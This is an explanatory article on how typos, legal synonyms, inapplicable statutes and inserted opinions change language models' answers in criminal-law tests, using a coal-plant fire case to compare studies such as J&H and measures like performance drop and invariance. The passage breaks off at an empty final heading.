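# Typos, legal synonyms and wrong statute citations: how errors in legal text mislead language models

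## Errors in legal text and how their effect on a model is measured

Lawyers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to research points of law, review contracts and draft pleadings, and some researchers have proposed using them to help judges decide cases. The documents given to these models often contain errors. A clerk may mistype a word, a police officer may use an everyday word where the statute has a technical one, or a search tool may attach a provision that does not apply. A lawyer should not be misled by such errors. To test whether a language model is, researchers introduce them deliberately. They take a legal question with a known answer, make a small change, called a perturbation, and compare the model's answers before and after.

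### One case in four versions

The case below adapts an example from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, a set of robustness tests built on Chinese criminal law.

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean | Zhao, a maintenance worker at a coal plant, was cutting a steel bracket above a conveyor belt. He negligently failed to wet the belt first, as the plant's safety rules required. Sparks set it alight, and the fire destroyed equipment worth three million yuan. |
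| Typing error | The same text, with "neglignetly" for "negligently" |
| Near-synonym | The same text, with "carelessly" for "negligently" |
| Inapplicable statute | The clean text, followed by: "Related law: whoever deliberately sets a fire and so endangers public safety commits arson." |

The correct charge each time is negligently causing a serious accident, an offence that covers people who break safety rules at work. Arson requires intent, and Zhao had none. But both cases involve a fire and heavy losses, so arson is a "similar crime", Hu and colleagues' term for an offence that legal professionals easily confuse with the correct one.

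Tests present such a case to a model in several forms. In Hu and colleagues' version of charge prediction, the model receives the facts and four options in random order, one correct crime and three similar ones, and has to return only the number of the correct option. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Ten law graduate students compiled the lists of similar crimes.

Statute selection is harder, because the model has to name every article that applies. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of Chinese judgments with an average of 4.53 applicable articles per case. Some articles define the offence, while others are general provisions, such as those on surrender to the police. Adding or dropping one article changes the set, so a model's answers will look less stable on this task than on a four-way choice, even if it understands the law equally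 well in both.

Exam questions mostly test knowledge of rules and are usually multiple choice, like those on a bar exam. In other tests, the model has to decide which of two parties should win a lawsuit, or whether a contract supports a given statement.

### Where an error enters the reasoning

Lawyers traditionally describe applying a rule as a syllogism. The major premise is the rule that whoever breaks safety rules at work and so causes a serious accident commits the offence. The minor premise is the facts of the case, in which Zhao cut steel above a dry belt, against the plant's rules, and a serious fire followed. The conclusion is that Zhao committed the offence.

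Applying a legal rule consists mostly of fitting the facts to it. Chinese criminal doctrine does this through four elements, and Hu and colleagues had legal experts mark them in their cases. The "subject" is the person who acts (a plant worker), and the "subjective aspect" is their state of mind (negligence). The "objective aspect" is the conduct and its result (cutting without wetting the belt, and the fire). The "object" is the interest the law protects (public safety).

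The arson article in the last version of Zhao's case can be mistaken for the major premise. A model that adopts it starts from the wrong rule, however well it reads the facts. The swap of "carelessly" for "negligently" affects the minor premise, where a word in the story has to match the mental state in the rule. Typing errors can fall on a word with legal weight, on one without it, such as "bracket", or on a citation. One wrong digit turns Article 134 of China's Criminal Law, on serious accidents at work, into Article 114, on arson. Hu and colleagues also alter the conclusion, for instance by adding a sentence in which a judge calls the act arson.

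### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

All the errors in the table are label-preserving changes, meaning they leave the correct legal answer (the "label") as it was. Replacing the negligent omission with "deliberately set the belt alight" is a label-changing change, because the correct answer becomes arson. Chen and colleagues write x for a case, τ(x) for the same case after a change, and f for the model. The model should satisfy f(τ(x)) = f(x) after a label-preserving change and f(τ(x)) = y′ after a label-changing one, where y′ is the new correct answer.

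Even a small edit can change the meaning of a legal text. Dropping a zero from the value of the property that the fire destroyed could take the loss below the level at which an accident counts as serious. *Brittlebench* (2026), a general test of how models respond to altered prompts, therefore treats a change as preserving meaning only if the expected answer to the task stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. This is easy to check for a typing error in an ordinary word. Checking a legal synonym takes a lawyer, because "negligently" has a fixed legal meaning that "carelessly" may not share.

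### Accuracy, performance drop and invariance

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of cases. To compare accuracy before and after a perturbation, Hu and colleagues use the performance drop ratio (PDR):

PDR = 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

Chen and colleagues add invariance, which ignores whether answers are right and asks only whether they stayed the same:

Invariance = cases with the same answer before and after ÷ all cases

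Suppose a model answers 100 cases. It gets 80 right on the clean text and 72 right once the text contains typing errors. The PDR is 1 − 0.72/0.80, or 10%. The obvious reading is that the errors spoiled eight answers and left the rest alone, but the same totals can arise like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 14 | 20 |
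| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Here 14 answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. At least 20 answers changed, so invariance is at most 80%. It may be lower, because another 14 answers were wrong both times and some of them may have moved from one wrong option to another. If only eight answers had changed, all from right to wrong, the PDR would still be 10% but invariance would be 92%.

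The PDR also depends on a model's original accuracy. A loss of eight percentage points gives a PDR of 10% if the model started at 80%, but 20% if it started at 40%. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 80% to random guessing has a PDR of only about 69%, because guessing still gets 25% right. A negative PDR means that accuracy rose after the text was changed.

Such cancellation is common. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten systems could tell if a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a statement. They kept the contract and question the same but varied whether other questions were visible, how many answers the model had to give, and in what order. In 22 of 30 comparisons, some answers improved while others got worse. The small model Qwen-3.5-4B scored 68 out of 90 both with and without other questions in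 view, although nine of its answers changed. Four became right, four became wrong, and one changed from one wrong option to another.

Those nine changes came from six questions, and on all six the model also varied when the request stayed exactly the same.

### Why a test needs a repeat-run control

If a model sometimes gives different answers to the same text, a simple before-and-after comparison will include changes that the typing errors didn't cause. A repeat-run control corrects for this by sending the clean text several times, counting how often the answers differ, and comparing that count with the one for the perturbed text. If a second run of the 100 clean cases changes 15 answers and the run with typing errors changes 20, the errors added roughly five changes. Lack of a control distorts invariance most, because every random change lowers it. In the PDR, random gains and losses tend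 to offset each other, though only roughly in a sample of 100. If each of the 20 changed answers in the table were equally likely to become right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still appear about one time in nine.

Many experimenters try to prevent random variation in a model's answers by setting its "temperature" to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. In law, the main evidence that this is not enough comes from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025).

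They started from 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge dissented, reasoning that a split panel indicates a hard question. They left out very short decisions, which tend to be decided on procedure, very long ones, which are hard to summarize, and cases that rest on the law of a single state. OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with instructions to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at the outcome. It also changed the names, since the original opinions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. Each question averaged about 665 words and ended by asking which party should prevail.

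Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of three models every question 20 times, at temperature zero and with the other settings as deterministic as the providers allowed. They define stability as the share of runs that return the most common answer. For example, if 14 answers are for one party and six are for the other, stability is 70%. They call a model unstable on a question if its stability is below 100%.

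| Model | Unstable questions | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% ± 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% ± 4.4 |

They also tested o1 itself on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28%), but its provider fixes its temperature at 1, so some variation was to be expected.

The models mostly gave inconsistent answers on different questions. All three were inconsistent on 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance if their instabilities were unrelated. One of the 24 concerned a Colorado law that closed certain criminal records to people who wanted them for direct advertising. The answer depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary. A model upheld the law when it found the restriction no broader than necessary and ruled against it otherwise. A legal expert who compared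 contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how the model weighed the arguments.

The 43% for GPT-4o is the share of questions on which at least one of 20 answers differed from the rest, so it is higher than the chance that a second run contradicts the first. When the split is 19 to 1, two runs picked at random disagree only 10% of the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions just short of full stability. The questions were also chosen to be close calls, and the models matched the actual rulings only 46% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The question about Zhao's fire has a clear answer, so the models would probably waver far less on it.

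Later measurements support this, with large differences between tasks. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) summarises its author's study, which ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions in the style of a bar exam, 17–61% consistent on complex legal analysis, and below 26% on complex research tasks. The author counted two answers as consistent only if both reasoning and outcome agreed, a stricter standard than naming the same winner.

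Zhang and colleagues sent newer models an identical question 12 times for each of 30 contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times for all 30 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 for 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 24. Answers to identical questions therefore still vary, though for some models the variation is now very small on short, structured questions. Longer outputs are less consistent. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) ran the same extraction program twice on 50 judgments with identical settings. The overlap between the two runs, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100%, was 78.3% for the legal issues and 73.2% for the laws cited.

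Each model needs its own control, because models differ in how often they reverse their answers when the same input is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed at most 0.24% of its verdicts on repetition, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 5–10%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which studied similar grading, found that setting the temperature to zero cut reversals from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

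The variation that remains at temperature zero seems to come from the systems that run the model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspected small rounding differences between servers or in the order of calculations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed a more specific explanation from Thinking Machines Lab: providers process requests in batches, batch size varies with the load on the server, and the arithmetic varies slightly with batch size. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Some providers have also withdrawn the temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, so repeating a prompt is the only way to learn how much the model's answers vary.

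### Two readings of a changed answer

Suppose a test has such a control, and the attached arson article still turns Zhao's accident into arson. Hu and colleagues treat this as evidence about how the model works. A model that reasoned from the rule and the facts would discard an article whose conditions the facts do not meet, so a model that follows the article is probably responding to words and patterns rather than law. Chen and colleagues also want a model to ignore the irrelevant article, but they do not treat stability as the goal. A model that answered "arson" to every question would be perfectly stable and useless. In their view, the test must also include changes to the facts that alter the correct answer, and a model passes only if it switches to arson when Zhao sets the belt alight on purpose.

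The disagreement is partly about whether a model misled by an error in the text has failed to reason from law at all or failed to tell which details matter. It is also about what would count as success, since a model could give the same answer despite every typo and synonym and still miss the one word that distinguishes an intentional crime from an accident.

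## The view that small errors expose missing legal reasoning

Hu and colleagues built J&H to test whether language models answer legal questions by deducing a conclusion from a rule and the facts or by matching words and patterns. They argue that people make mistakes when writing judicial documents, but "legal experts tend to overlook these mistakes and make judgments based on logic". Such a mistake doesn't change the rule or the material facts, so a reader who reasons from them should reach the same conclusion. If a model reaches a different one, something other than the law and the facts has changed its answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that such a model has learned which words tend to accompany which crimes, but not the law that connects them.

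In Zhao's case, a model might pick the right charge on the clean text because "plant" and "safety rules" usually appear in accident cases. Its score would then poorly predict how it handles a report that describes the same events in other words. Hu and colleagues see this as a serious risk in proposals to use models as judges. They are more cautious about reasoning itself, writing that models misled by errors "may not utilize logic in their judgments". Their argument assumes that each change leaves the correct charge the same and would not sway a lawyer, and accuracy figures cannot establish either premise.

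### The attacks and their results

Hu and colleagues took 3,323 cases from LEVEN and 15,806 from CAIL2018, both Chinese collections. LEVEN marks the legal events in each case, and CAIL2018 records charges, statutory articles and prison terms. They tested five general and law-specific models, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3. Legal experts annotated the synonyms and the elements of the crimes.

Using similar crimes as wrong options matters to the argument. If the alternatives in Zhao's case were bigamy and tax evasion, a model could find the right answer from the setting alone. Because arson is one of the options, the model has to take into account that Zhao acted negligently.

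Hu and colleagues call their changes "knowledge injection attacks" and aim them at each part of the syllogism. The table gives the share of original accuracy lost to each attack (the PDR).

| Part attacked | Change to the input | PDR |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | Add the provisions of the correct crime | Negative (accuracy rose) |
| Major premise | Add the provisions of a similar crime | 3% to 31% |
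| Minor premise | Replace ordinary words with synonyms | Almost zero |
| Minor premise | Replace legal terms with synonyms | 5% to 10% |
| Conclusion | Add a stated opinion on the charge | Up to 44% |

Zhao distinguishes ordinary synonyms, such as "blaze" for "fire", from legal ones, such as "carelessly" for "negligently". Another attack on the minor premise inserts elements of a different crime into the facts.

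Hu and colleagues also tested whether the position of the inserted text affects a model's answer. In law it should not, since the arson article fits Zhao's conduct no better at the top of the input than at the bottom. If moving the same sentence changes the answer, the model is reacting to layout, and nobody can defend the change by arguing that the sentence added facts.

### What the size of the losses can show

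The main paper reports no repeat runs, so some of the changed answers may be random. The averages are still fairly reliable because the samples are large. Suppose 15% of answers changed at random between two runs of the 3,323 LEVEN cases, with gains and losses equally likely. The number of correct answers would typically change by about 22, or 0.7 percentage points. A model that starts at 80% and has a PDR of 5% loses four points, far more than chance would produce.

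Two of the attacks also work as rough controls. Swapping ordinary words changes the text in much the same way as swapping legal terms, but it barely lowered the models' accuracy, so editing alone does not explain the 5–10% loss on legal terms. Adding the correct provisions lengthens the input as adding the wrong ones does, but it raised accuracy, so the wrong provisions do harm through their content.

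How the models use that content is less clear. A model that picks the option most like the added text would gain from the right article and lose from the wrong one, which is the kind of word matching Hu and colleagues suspect. But a model that treats the added law as guidance and tries to apply it would produce the same results, and people who attach a statute to a question usually mean it to be used. Such a model relies too heavily on the text it is given, which is a different fault from having no grasp of the law.

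In the worst result in J&H, a stated opinion reduced a model's accuracy by 44% relative to its original level. A model that always followed an opinion naming a similar crime would get every case wrong and have a PDR of 100%. With legal synonyms, the models lost 10% or less of their original accuracy. These losses differ in degree, so they fit poorly with a yes-or-no conclusion about whether a model reasons.

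Net accuracy may also hide evidence that supports Hu and colleagues' view. If gains and losses cancelled out in the test of ordinary synonyms, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' contract tests, the models depend more on wording than J&H suggests. The number of flipped answers can be large. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested three small open models on grade-school mathematics and found that changes that kept a problem's meaning flipped 45.1% of answers from Mistral-7B, the worst of the three. Writing numbers in another format did more damage than changing names.

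### Whether the correct charge stayed the same

The argument fails for any change that alters the right answer. Adding the arson article does not alter it, because a statute that does not fit Zhao's conduct cannot change what he did. Inserting elements of another crime could change the right answer. For example, adding that Zhao had wanted the plant to burn would supply the intent that arson requires. A model that switched to arson would then be right, but J&H would still score the switch as an error. A lawyer would have to check the wording of each insertion to find out how often this happens.

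An earlier paper, *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022), scored a very similar insertion the opposite way. It took 200 cases of forcible seizure, in which an offender snatches someone's property, and added that the offender was "armed with a knife" or "armed with a baton". Under Chinese law a weapon turns the offence into robbery, so a model failed if it kept its original answer. The five models were classifiers trained to predict charges from Chinese case descriptions, a generation older than the chatbots in J&H.

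| Model | Kept "forcible seizure" after "baton" | Kept it after "knife" |
|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| FewShot | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| BiLSTM | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| BERT | 88.0% | 14.5% |
| Lawformer | 84.0% | 48.0% |

Knives are much more common than batons in robbery cases. BERT, a general language model that the researchers had trained on charges, nearly always identified robbery when the weapon was a knife but seldom when it was a baton. The results were similar for theft that becomes robbery through violence. BERT kept the original charge of theft in 26% of cases when the thief hurt pursuers with a switchblade, but in 88% when he sprayed guards with pepper. An and colleagues conclude that such models memorise common phrases without learning their legal significance.

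This comparison is better evidence of word matching than most of J&H's results. Both wordings call for the same new charge, so no lawyer could justify treating them differently, and the comparison does not depend on what experts would overlook. BiLSTM failed in another way, treating knife and baton alike but missing the robbery in more than four out of five cases.

An and colleagues then removed from each case every sentence that bore on one of the four elements of the crime. A court may not convict if an element is missing, but the models usually kept the original charge. They did so in 57–71% of cases without the conduct and, depending on the model and element, in 75–92% of cases without the subject's mental state or identity, with one exception at 67%. Their training may be partly why, since CAIL contains no innocent defendants and An and colleagues could add only 462. J&H cannot be used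 to test for this fault because all four of its options are crimes, so a model cannot answer that the facts prove none of them.

### Typing errors and the comparison with lawyers

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues list typos among the mistakes they collected and write that models "are likely to be misled by typographical errors". But the attacks listed in the main paper include no misspellings or other changes to single characters. Hu and colleagues may count a wrongly chosen word as a typo, in which case the synonym results are the relevant ones. Even then, J&H does not measure the effect of misspellings like "neglignetly".

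The argument also starts from the premise that experts pass over these errors, but the main paper reports no test in which lawyers answered the altered cases. The premise is plausible for a misspelt word. It is less obvious for a colleague's firm opinion that the act was arson, or for a wrong article that a clerk has placed in the file, and these changes lowered the models' performance most. If they also misled lawyers to some extent, the models would share this weakness with people who are accepted as capable of legal reasoning.

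Psychology gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss both effects in *Deflating Deflationism* and point out that neither leads psychologists to conclude that people think only by association. A fire and a heavy loss might suggest arson to a model or a tired judge in much the same way.

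### From a changed answer to a missing ability

Grzankowski and colleagues call the general form of this argument the "robustness strategy". They argue that a model with some ability should succeed at all the tasks for which that ability is enough, so when it fails at some of them, we should become less confident that it has the ability. They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will begin to suspect that the student has memorised the answers.

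They accept that such failures are evidence of a missing ability, but only to the extent that no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having that ability. They rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

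J&H leaves room for such explanations. A model that may return only a number cannot write out the elements of the offence and check them against the facts. The results are therefore about quick answers, and the same model could do better or worse when it works through the case in writing. Poor quick answers do not prove that a model lacks the ability to reason about law, and neither would the failure of any of the three remedies Hu and colleagues tried.

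The losses from wrong statutes and stated opinions may also come from difficulty in judging legal authority. *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, which compares legal with medical questions, argues that performance in law often depends less on inference than on deciding which outside authority is valid and applicable. A model could apply rules competently and still be bad at telling a binding provision from an irrelevant one. In Zhao's case, its mistake would be to accept the arson article as its starting point, from which it would conclude that he committed arson. This explanation only partly defends the model's legal reasoning, because checking whether a rule's conditions are met is a central part of that reasoning. A model that applied the arson article properly would check for intent, find none and reject the charge.

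Explaining away every failure is also a danger. *Representation in large language models* (2025) warns against reading poor performance as proof of missing competence, but it also describes how breakdowns can reveal a shortcut. Its example is Maha, who finds her way by a rule about right turns. She does well until one of the turns is blocked or she is in a different city. Her errors reveal the rule because they occur exactly where it would lead her wrong. By this standard, the gap between "knife" and "baton" is good evidence that BERT relies on a shortcut, since a memorised phrase would produce that gap. A 7% loss on legal synonyms is weaker evidence, because several causes could produce it.

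A model can also hold legal information that it does not use. An and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of their charge-prediction models to see whether these encoded which element of a crime a sentence described. The classifier did far better than chance. For traffic accident cases, it scored 84.9 out of 100 on BERT's representations, against 19.3 for random labels. Yet BERT's prediction did not take the baton into account. Versions of the language models that had not been trained to predict charges usually did slightly better on this test. An and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts the models learned in training. One model had learned to associate "did not pay back money" with misappropriation of funds, and it applied the association even when the phrase described events after the investigation had begun, which have no bearing on the charge.

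Hu and colleagues want to infer from J&H whether models have learned both legal knowledge and the logic for using it. These results suggest that a model can have one without the other, and we cannot tell which is missing from a change in the final answer.

### The same argument in mathematics

A dispute about math problems shows how easily this inference can go wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used templates to produce 50 new versions of a set of 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test. Scores fell across 25 models, and the paper concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

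Długosz (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers on average than the originals, which accounted for the result in half of the remaining cases. Where a real loss remained, the causes differed by model. Some models were weak at arithmetic, for instance, and others assigned numbers to the wrong quantities. *GSM-Symbolic* reports significant changes for most models using a simpler test, and argues that extensive statistical testing would add little to its main point.

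The statistical objection applies less to J&H, which has thousands of cases, than to *GSM-Symbolic*, which began with 100. A closer parallel is the larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*'s new problems, which made them harder regardless of whether a model had memorised the old ones. Inserting an element of another crime may likewise make a legal question harder, or turn it into a different question.

Models with similar losses can also fail for different reasons. *Fragile Reasoning* examined three models of about the same size using patching, which copies parts of a model's internal state from a run on the original problem into a run on the reworded one to see whether the right answer returns. Patching restored the right answer in only three of 60 cases for Mistral-7B, which suggests that the fault was spread through the model. The other two models failed in different ways. "Matching words" may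 therefore describe several faults that need different remedies.

### How far the results carry over to newer models

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3 are now several generations old, so J&H's percentages should not be read as estimates for current systems. Sensitivity to rewording seems to decline as models improve. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic* into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, from the small phi4-mini to o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. The stronger models handled surface changes that kept a problem's meaning well, but all four did worse under at least one kind of change.

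That evidence comes from mathematics, where a stray sentence seldom has any authority behind it. The evidence from law is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues found that misleading insertions still easily swayed GPT-5.2. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to J&H with the same first author, found no sign that more recent models were less biased. Most of the 16 models it tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, but the one reasoning model, from DeepSeek, did not do significantly better.

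The follow-up studied details that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's gender or whether the court broadcast the trial. It also corrected two weaknesses in the earlier design. First, it excluded cases in which the changed detail could matter legally, since a defendant's occupation, for example, may be relevant to a charge of accepting bribes. Second, it separated inconsistency from bias. At temperature zero, changing a detail altered the models' output in over 15% of cases on average, but some of these changes may be random. The study therefore tested whether the prison terms moved in a consistent direction, which random variation would not cause, and found systematic bias in 14 of 15 models.

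*LLMs on Trial* found that the models whose sentences came closest to those of real judges were also more biased. Hu, Xue and colleagues think models become more accurate partly by learning the patterns in past judgments, including patterns with no legal basis. If so, a model can be accurate on ordinary cases while relying on the wrong things, which is what J&H set out to show.

### What would follow about reasoning

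If all of J&H's figures hold and none of the changes to the text altered the correct charge, then in some cases, beyond those that random variation would explain, something other than the rule and the facts affected the model's answer. That is enough to worry a court considering relying on such a model. A defendant whose charge changes because someone attached the wrong article has been treated unjustly, whatever happened inside the model.

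The rule and the facts could still have played a part. A model's answer might depend on them along with other cues, and change only when those cues are strong or the case is close. That would explain why a confident opinion did so much more damage than a synonym. The cases in which the answer did not change do not prove that the model reasoned, either, since the original words may have pointed more strongly to the right charge than the inserted words did to the wrong one.

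One way to test whether a rule affects a model's answer is to change the rule and keep the facts fixed. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) does this with European Court of Human Rights cases, US Supreme Court cases and contracts. It has the model write out its reasoning twice, once under the authority that the question concerns and once under a different one. In an invented example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent, and whether this is a violation depends on which right the court is asked to apply. The study records whether the reasoning mentions the authority, whether the verdict changes, and whether the verdict is already fixed inside the model before the authority is first mentioned. If it is already fixed, the citation probably did not affect the verdict.

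Two authorities can lead to the same outcome, so an unchanged verdict is not always a fault in this design. *Cited but Not Consulted* therefore relies most on a subset of cases in which the correct answers under the two authorities differ. A model that gives the same answer twice in one of these cases must be wrong at least once.

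## The view that a model should react to some changes and not others

A model can be as wrong to keep its answer as to change it. Chen and colleagues start from two demands that people make of any court, that it treat like cases alike and that it treat cases differently when the law gives a reason to. J&H tests only the first. A model could do well on such a test by paying little attention to detail, and then miss the one detail that decides a case.

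In criminal law, changing a single word can change the offence, as with "Zhao negligently set the belt alight" and "Zhao intentionally set the belt alight". It also matters which verb the word modifies. If Zhao intentionally skipped the wetting but neither wanted nor expected a fire, he is still guilty only of the accident offence, because the offence depends on his mental state about the result. A model that switched to arson whenever it saw "intentionally" would get this case wrong.

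Software that compares texts tends to miss small edits that change a law's meaning. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, each meant to alter what the law requires. One edit replaced "doit" (must) with "peut" (may). About 93% of the words stayed the same. On seven common measures of similarity in meaning, the edits moved the scores only 2–4% of the way from those for an identical sentence to those for an unrelated one. A DeepSeek chatbot graded how well the edited sentences preserved the legal meaning and gave them 6.69 out of ten on average. It gave lower scores when "must" became "may" (4.72) than when "may" became "must" (8.02), although both edits change the law.

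Researchers who use a similarity score to check that an edit is harmless could therefore accept one that reverses a legal duty. But Baral did not include harmless rewordings for comparison, so a measure that reacted to every edit would also have passed. A test needs both harmless rewordings and edits that change the meaning to distinguish such a measure from one that reacts only to changes in meaning.

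### Two families of tests

Chen and colleagues call their two kinds of test "should-not-change" and "should-change". Zhao's case gives a pair for each.

| Test | Before | After | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should not change | Zhao cut the bracket without wetting the belt, and sparks set it alight. | Sparks set the belt alight when Zhao cut the bracket without wetting it. | Keep the accident charge |
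| Should change | Zhao negligently set the belt alight. | Zhao intentionally set the belt alight. | Switch to arson |

On this view, a model's answer should not change in response to rewording, irrelevant background, personal details such as the defendant's wealth, or references to statutes that do not apply. It should change when the facts that a rule depends on change, including conduct, mental state, the amount of money involved and exceptions such as self-defence.

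Invariance is the measure for changes that should not affect the answer. For changes that should affect it, Chen and colleagues use change alignment, which their main text defines as the share of those changes after which the model's answer differs (f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)). This formula counts any different answer, including a wrong one, so a model that changed its answer for Zhao from the accident offence to tax evasion would get full credit.

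The appendix instead defines alignment as the average score on label-changing cases, where the score reflects how well the new answer matches the new correct set of statutes. This measure is better because it penalises a change in the wrong direction. The paper does not make clear which definition produced the published figures.

### GPT-5.2's scores

For the should-change tests, Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases from templates for crimes such as bribery, drug dealing and theft. Each pair is labelled with the edits made, whether the correct statutes should change, and the correct statutes before and after. In one bribery case, the edits add a go-between, a benefit and the suspect's surrender to the police. The surrender means that Article 67, which allows a lighter sentence, now applies.

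The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without LexGuard, the checking system that Chen and colleagues propose. The definitions are based on their appendix.

| Score | What it measures | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Should change** | | |
| Overall score | Average match with the correct statutes after an edit | 72.4% |
| Change alignment | Average match where the edit alters the correct statutes | 74.3% |
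| Statute correctness | Exact match with the new set of statutes | 69.1% |
| **Should not change** | | |
| Invariance | Cases in which the whole set of statutes stays the same | 5.7% |
| Attack success rate | Cases answered correctly at first that then go wrong | 56.3% |
| Clean-correct retention | Cases answered correctly both before and after, out of all cases | 0.8% |
| F1 | Overlap with the correct statutes after the attack | 40.1% |
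| **Similar statutes** | | |
| Positive exactness | Exactly the right articles chosen from a group of similar ones | 58.6% |
| Gold omission | At least one correct article left out | 39.4% |
| Wrong similar selection | At least one wrong article chosen from the group | 6.4% |

On the should-change tests, GPT-5.2 failed to produce the exact new set in about three cases out of ten. These cases are easy in some respects. They involve an average of 1.65 applicable statutes, and a decisive fact is easier to spot in a text of two or three sentences. They average 135 Chinese characters, whereas the facts in the real judgments that Chen and colleagues use elsewhere average 889 characters in one collection and 654 in another.

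### What an invariance of 6% means

The 5.7%, which suggests near-total instability, comes from a particularly hostile part of the suite, where the researchers add text to a case to try to manipulate the model into a different answer. It therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 changes its answer after a typing error or a synonym.

It also depends on a strict rule that the whole set of statutes must stay the same, so dropping a reference to surrender counts as much as replacing theft with murder. The judgments in this test have about five applicable articles each. If a model kept each of five articles 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would keep the full set only 59% of the time. To keep the full set 6% of the time, it would have to keep each article about 57% of the time. This calculation ignores any articles the model adds.

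GPT-5.2 rarely named exactly the right set even before anyone altered the cases. If 56.3% of its initially correct answers went wrong and the ones that stayed correct made up 0.8% of all cases, then it was right in only about 2% of cases at the start. The attack success rate therefore describes only those cases.

General provisions are probably the main reason for the instability. In one collection of judgments, 71% of the offence-defining articles that GPT-5.2 listed were correct, compared with 23% of the general ones, which cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending. A model that adds general provisions so freely will often list different ones the second time. Chen and colleagues report no repeat runs on unaltered cases, so some of the instability may be unrelated to the added text.

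For the same reasons, comparing 74% with 6% would be misleading. The 74% comes from short invented cases with one or two statutes, the 6% comes from long judgments with about five, and the scoring rules differ. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is good at changing its answer and bad at keeping it.

### Similar statutes

In another test, the model is given a group of statutes that lawyers can confuse, such as those on theft and fraud or on robbery and extortion, and has to choose only those that apply. GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right ones in 58.6% of the cases where at least one applied. It left out a correct statute far more often (39.4% of cases) than it picked a wrong one (6.4%).

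In J&H, the model has to choose one of four similar crimes, so any failure to recognise the right one is counted as confusing it with another. When GPT-5.2 was free to leave an article out, it seldom confused one offence with another and more often failed to see that an article applied. In court, the first error could lead to a conviction for the wrong crime and the second could lead to a valid charge being dropped, but a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between them.

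### Changes of wording and changes of fact

If models responded to legal relevance, they would process new phrasing easily and new facts carefully. Chen and colleagues break down their results by type of edit for only one system, using 296 cases. That system, LexGuard, combines GPT-5.2 with a program that checks statutory conditions.

LexGuard's answers matched the correct statutes about equally well after changes of expression (83.2%) and changes to the defendant's conduct (82.4%). They matched less well after changes to the amount involved (78.0%), the consequences (73.7%) and the defendant's mental state or role (71.2%). The gap between changes of expression and changes of mental state or role was much wider for offence-defining articles alone (78.1% against 51.2%). If this holds up, the system is weakest on changes of mental state or role, which include the difference between Zhao's accident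 and arson.

The evidence is thin, however, because only 24 cases involved mental state or role, and LexGuard returned an answer for about 20 of them. The categories also overlap. A different set of statutes applied in 42% of the cases listed under "expression" and 55% of those listed under "noise", so these cases cannot all involve only changes of wording. A case can contain several edits, which probably explains the overlap and makes it hard to tell which edit caused an error.

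### Verdicts that stay when the facts or the law change

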